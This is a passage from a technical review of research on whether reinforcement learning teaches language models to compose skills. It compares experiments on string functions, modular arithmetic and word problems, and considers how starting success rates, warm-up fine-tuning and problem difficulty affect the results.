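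For the other test, Park and colleagues removed all puzzles of the form A/B + C from the training data, along with the four-number forms that extend it, such as A/B + C + D. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce the missing forms, beginning with the three-number one. Before RL, the base models could already write expressions of these forms, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that required them, even with 512 times the training budget. They had little or no ability to tell when to use the forms. Park and colleagues consider their findings compatible with both sharpening and discovery.

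They also found that structure affects difficulty at a fixed length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's four-number expressions were correct 88% of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% with three numbers before the division sign and one after, and 61% with one before and three after, as in A/(B − C/D). In that last form, the model has to choose the division before it has worked out the bracket. Each of Yuan and colleagues' levels may likewise mix easy and hard structures, which is the kind of averaging they criticise in other benchmarks.

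### What counts as new

Researchers can agree on the mathematics and still describe the result differently. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* shows that RL makes a step more common if the model already takes it sometimes and taking it raises the chance of success. The paper describes this as expanding what the model can do, while Wu and colleagues treat much the same requirement as a limit on what RL can do.

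Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that we can't say whether RL creates new capabilities without specifying what the base model could do. Qu would say a model learned to compose if it had mastered the parts before RL, and complete solutions went from absent or extremely rare to findable within a realistic number of tries.

The verdict on the string experiment depends on which definition one adopts:

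| A skill is new if... | Does the string experiment show one? |
|---|---|
| the base model gives every correct answer a probability of exactly zero | No, and no experiment could, because every possible text has some probability |
| the base model fails within a fixed number of tries | Yes for some problems at 1,024 tries, but perhaps not at 100,000 |
| the base model has the parts but almost never assembles them | Yes for the RFT base, but unknown for the original Llama |
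| the model builds structures missing from its training, at a familiar length | Unknown, because the scores do not separate structures |

Yuan and colleagues' definition, which requires "previously unsolvable problems", and the small probability threshold that Wu and colleagues use both belong in the second row. The two groups differ mainly over how rare a success must be before it stops counting as something the model can do. In practice, where to draw that line depends partly on whether anyone can check the answers. A developer with an automatic check can pick out one correct answer from a thousand tries by the RFT base, but without a way to check, the developer can't tell which answer is correct.

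## What a model needs before RL can teach it to compose

Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs only the atomic skills before RL can teach it to combine them. But in *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that RL taught their model to solve longer combinations only if supervised fine-tuning had already included some short ones. They describe this as "in tension" with Yuan and colleagues' result.

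### A case where atomic skills were not enough

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the numbers 0 to 10 exist and larger results wrap around, so 7 + 8 = 4. Each question replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols and lists what each symbol stands for. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and some steps to apply to it. An inversion problem gives the steps and the result, and the model has to find the starting number.

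A composition problem chains several of these together, and each answer feeds into the next part. With ordinary digits, a two-part problem might be:

1. Multiplying an unknown number by 3 gives 1. What is the number? (It is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which wraps around to 1.)
2. Add that answer to 9. What is the result? (It is 2, because 13 wraps around to 2.)

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Both versions trained on evaluation and inversion problems with two to five steps, and one also trained on two-part composition problems. They then used RL to train both versions on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all. The researchers conclude that RL can strengthen composition but not teach it from scratch.

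"Composition" means something different here than in the string task, though. Even the version that failed had learned to carry out up to five arithmetic steps in a row, which is roughly what a Level 5 string problem requires. It lacked practice with questions divided into parts, where the answer to one part is needed for another. The two-part examples may have taught the model this format as much as the skill of composing.

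The training differed in other ways that could matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a model about a fifth the size of Yuan and colleagues' Llama, and trained it with RL on 1,024 problems instead of 50,000. They also penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, whereas Yuan and colleagues had switched that penalty off.

### How often the model succeeds at the start

Another possible explanation is that the two models began RL with different chances of success, though neither group tested this. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, and their RFT base could solve most of these given enough tries. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three-part problems, on which their model may almost never have composed correctly.

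Suppose a model solves two-part problems 10% of the time, and each further part is equally hard. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. GRPO gives the model no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

| Parts | Success per try | Groups of eight with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 57% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 23% |
| 4 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Guessing complicates this, because there are only 11 possible answers. A model that guesses is right about 9% of the time, so it still earns rewards, but they teach it very little about composing. A formula from *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* shows why. Let p be the share of answers that contain a useful step, such as carrying the first result into the second part. Let Δ be how much more often answers with that step are correct than answers without it. Then

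share among correct answers = p + p(1 − p)Δ / overall success rate

If 10% of answers contain the step, and the step raises the chance of success from 9% to 50%, it appears in 38% of the correct answers, so RL has a strong signal to reinforce it. But if the model makes so many other mistakes that the step raises the chance of success only from 9% to 10%, it appears in 11% of the correct answers, and RL has hardly any signal.

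Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment fits this explanation. They taught models to solve both kinds of problem by working forward from the start, by working backward from the result, or by either method. RL then used problems with six to nine steps, and these were the scores on new problems of that length:

| Method taught | Problem type | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
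| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

RL failed only where the model started close to the 9% it could get by guessing. Wherever it started at 27% or more, it ended above 94%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead emphasize that RL mostly taught the model to choose the better of two methods it already knew. These two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that knows only an unsuitable method also starts near chance.

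A direct test would be to run RL on two-part problems, starting with the version that had never seen a composition problem. If it learned to solve them, and then longer ones, most of the disagreement with Yuan and colleagues would disappear. If it failed despite some real successes at the start, earlier training on composition would matter for more than making early successes possible.

### Warming up a model that never succeeds

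Shin and colleagues provide better evidence that the starting success rate matters, using Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They trained a 14-million-parameter model on problems with one and two functions, then tried to teach it problems with five using RL. The model generated 80 million tokens of answers without producing a correct one, so it never received a reward.

The model had the atomic skills but failed when it had to produce the whole chain itself. When a program gave it one function at a time and passed each output to the next step, it solved 77% of the five-function problems, which implies about 95% accuracy per function.

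Shin and colleagues joined the steps from those answers into complete solutions for 512 problems and briefly fine-tuned the model on them as a warm-up. They kept the wrong solutions, so only 77% had the right final answer, but the warm-up was enough for RL to start working. They did the same with four-function problems, and with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to write Python programs combining three functions.

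| Task | Before training | After warm-up | After warm-up and RL | RL alone, with twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five string functions | 0% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Four string functions | 0.2% | 38.7% | 50.1% | Under 3% |
| Three Python functions | 3.3% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

RL alone worked on the Python task, where the model occasionally succeeded from the start, and the warm-up mainly made training more efficient. On the string tasks, where the model almost never succeeded, RL alone achieved little or nothing. The tasks and models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting success rate.

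The five-function result also shows that some earlier practice at composition isn't always enough. Shin and colleagues' model had trained on every ordered pair of functions, but RL still couldn't teach it chains of five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had also seen only two-part compositions, yet RL taught it to solve problems with three to five parts. So earlier training on composition doesn't predict whether RL will work. The model's chance of solving the problems used in RL seems to be a better predictor.

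Another experiment by Shin and colleagues may help explain why Yuan and colleagues' RFT base did so badly. Shin's team fine-tuned a Qwen model on 119 single commands for processing text, then gave it instructions with several steps. It answered about 70% of them with a single command, much as the RFT base often dealt with one function and stopped. After just one round of fine-tuning on two-command solutions, the model used the right number of commands in most cases.

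After three rounds of training on solutions of up to four commands, the model averaged 88% accuracy on problems with two to six commands. Next-token training can therefore teach composition, although it largely failed to do so in Yuan and colleagues' RFT run. The training answers may explain the difference, because some correct answers in the RFT run may have skipped a function, whereas Shin and colleagues built theirs from separate steps, so every step was present. In the first round, 91% of the answers built this way were correct, compared with 8% when the model tried to solve the same problems in one go.

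The drawback is that someone has to break the problem into steps. That is easy when the question lists the functions in order, but much harder for a mathematics problem where finding the steps is most of the difficulty.

### Practising skills together

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* separates two things a model has to learn in order to compose. Skills are the operations, such as reversing a string. Routing determines which earlier results go into the next operation. For example, the third function in a chain might receive only the first function's output, or the first two outputs joined together. A model could know every function and still fail because it sends the wrong string to one of them.

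The experiments used the same Llama model as Yuan and colleagues, 24 of their string functions and 10 kinds of routing. In most experiments, supervised fine-tuning had already introduced the model to composition through three-function problems. In the first comparison, this model received 300 steps of RL on either single operations or three-function problems, and was then tested on new combinations of four.

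| Training | Accuracy on four functions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on single operations | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on three-function problems | 42.6% |

Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap between RL on single functions and RL on pairs. Here, the model had already seen composition during fine-tuning, but RL still had to reward it.

In another experiment, the model learned all 24 functions in fine-tuning, but 8 were withheld from RL. This lowered accuracy on problems that needed those 8. Adding them back to RL as single-function problems recovered only part of the loss, and the benefit didn't extend well to longer chains. Adding problems that combined them with other functions recovered much more. Withholding a kind of routing had a similar effect, and there the simplest combinations were the most useful to add back.

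Shin and colleagues found the same weakness without RL. They trained the model on 30 of the text-processing commands individually but left them out of every multi-command training example. Accuracy fell from 88% to 73% when a problem included one of those commands, and to 46% when it included only those commands.

All the functions in Yuan and colleagues' main test were in this position. The model's success on new pairs shows that the ability to compose can transfer to such functions, but the withholding experiments suggest the transfer is incomplete. This may be one reason accuracy dropped so quickly on longer chains.

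RL was also poor at making up for functions missing from fine-tuning. In a further experiment, fine-tuning either covered every function or left out four, while RL always used the full set. The scores are for combinations that appeared in neither stage:

| Fine-tuning data | Functions combined | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 2 | 30% | 67% |
| All functions | 3 | 22% | 55% |
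| Four functions missing | 2 | 24% | 52% |
| Four functions missing | 3 | 15% | 36% |

The omission made almost no difference on combinations the model had trained on. Accuracy after RL was at least 96% either way, so a developer who tested only those combinations would miss the problem.

The researchers also varied how many combinations fine-tuning and RL shared, while keeping the functions the same. Models did best on new combinations when the two stages shared none, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in RL. The researchers recommend using fine-tuning to introduce every skill in some combination, and saving other combinations for RL. This ordering held in longer runs, but it comes from an artificial task in which researchers can list every skill, and nobody has such a list for mathematics or programming.

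### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Problems can also be too easy for RL to teach a model much. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL on problems with two to five steps, the same lengths as in fine-tuning, the models that knew only one method got worse at problems with six to nine steps. The forward model's accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, and the backward model's fell from 24.5% to 18.4%.

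Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the best difficulty for RL problems. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on problems from one of four ranges, the easiest with 7 to 10 operations and the hardest with 17 to 20. In testing, they counted an answer as correct only if every required step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

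On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. RL training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 tries, consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less effective, because they were too far beyond what the model could do.

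Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the debate. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and code that pretraining had covered heavily, while Yuan and colleagues chose a task with more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on one try but solves at least once in many tries. They also suggest choosing new problems as the model improves, because it will become able to solve some that it couldn't before.

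This explains a lot, but it doesn't show whether atomic skills alone are enough, because Zhang and colleagues' model had practised combining up to 10 operations before RL. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. In pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, such as animals in zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in schools. RL then used problems of all lengths in both kinds of story.

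When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve longer problems of that kind. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model needed to know the basics in the new setting, but it could apply what it had learned elsewhere about composing.

The same may be true of Llama in the string experiment, if it had already learned to evaluate nested functions in pretraining. In that case, the experiment would show only that atomic skills are enough for a model that has already learned to compose something else. Abdulsalam and colleagues' rewriting game provides similar evidence, since their model learned shortcuts only if pretraining had included practice at applying several rules in succession.

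Zhang and colleagues also tested a stage between pretraining and RL, in which the model trained on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same total compute, this stage followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. As in Shin and colleagues' warm-up, next-token training prepared the model to learn from difficult problems during RL.

### Skills that have to be merged

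Yuan and colleagues blame the models' failure to combine skills in *OMEGA* on training that never rewarded it, and the comparison between RL on single operations and RL on three-function problems supports them. But *OMEGA*'s problems also require a harder kind of composition. Its designers deliberately avoided problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after another. In one example, the training problems ask for the highest common factor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

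- x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1, which equals (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)
- x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which equals (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. A model that simply chained the two skills would find the real roots of each polynomial and look for shared ones. The first has one real root, 1, and the second has 2 and −2, so the model would wrongly answer that the polynomials share no factor. To get the right answer, it has to use the fact that polynomials have factors much as whole numbers do, and adapt the method.

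In the string task, by contrast, each function works the same way inside a chain as it does alone, and the question gives the order. RL that rewards solving combined problems might still help with *OMEGA*, but the string experiment gives little reason to expect it. A fair test would be to reward a model for solving problems that require merging some pairs of skills, then evaluate it on other pairs.
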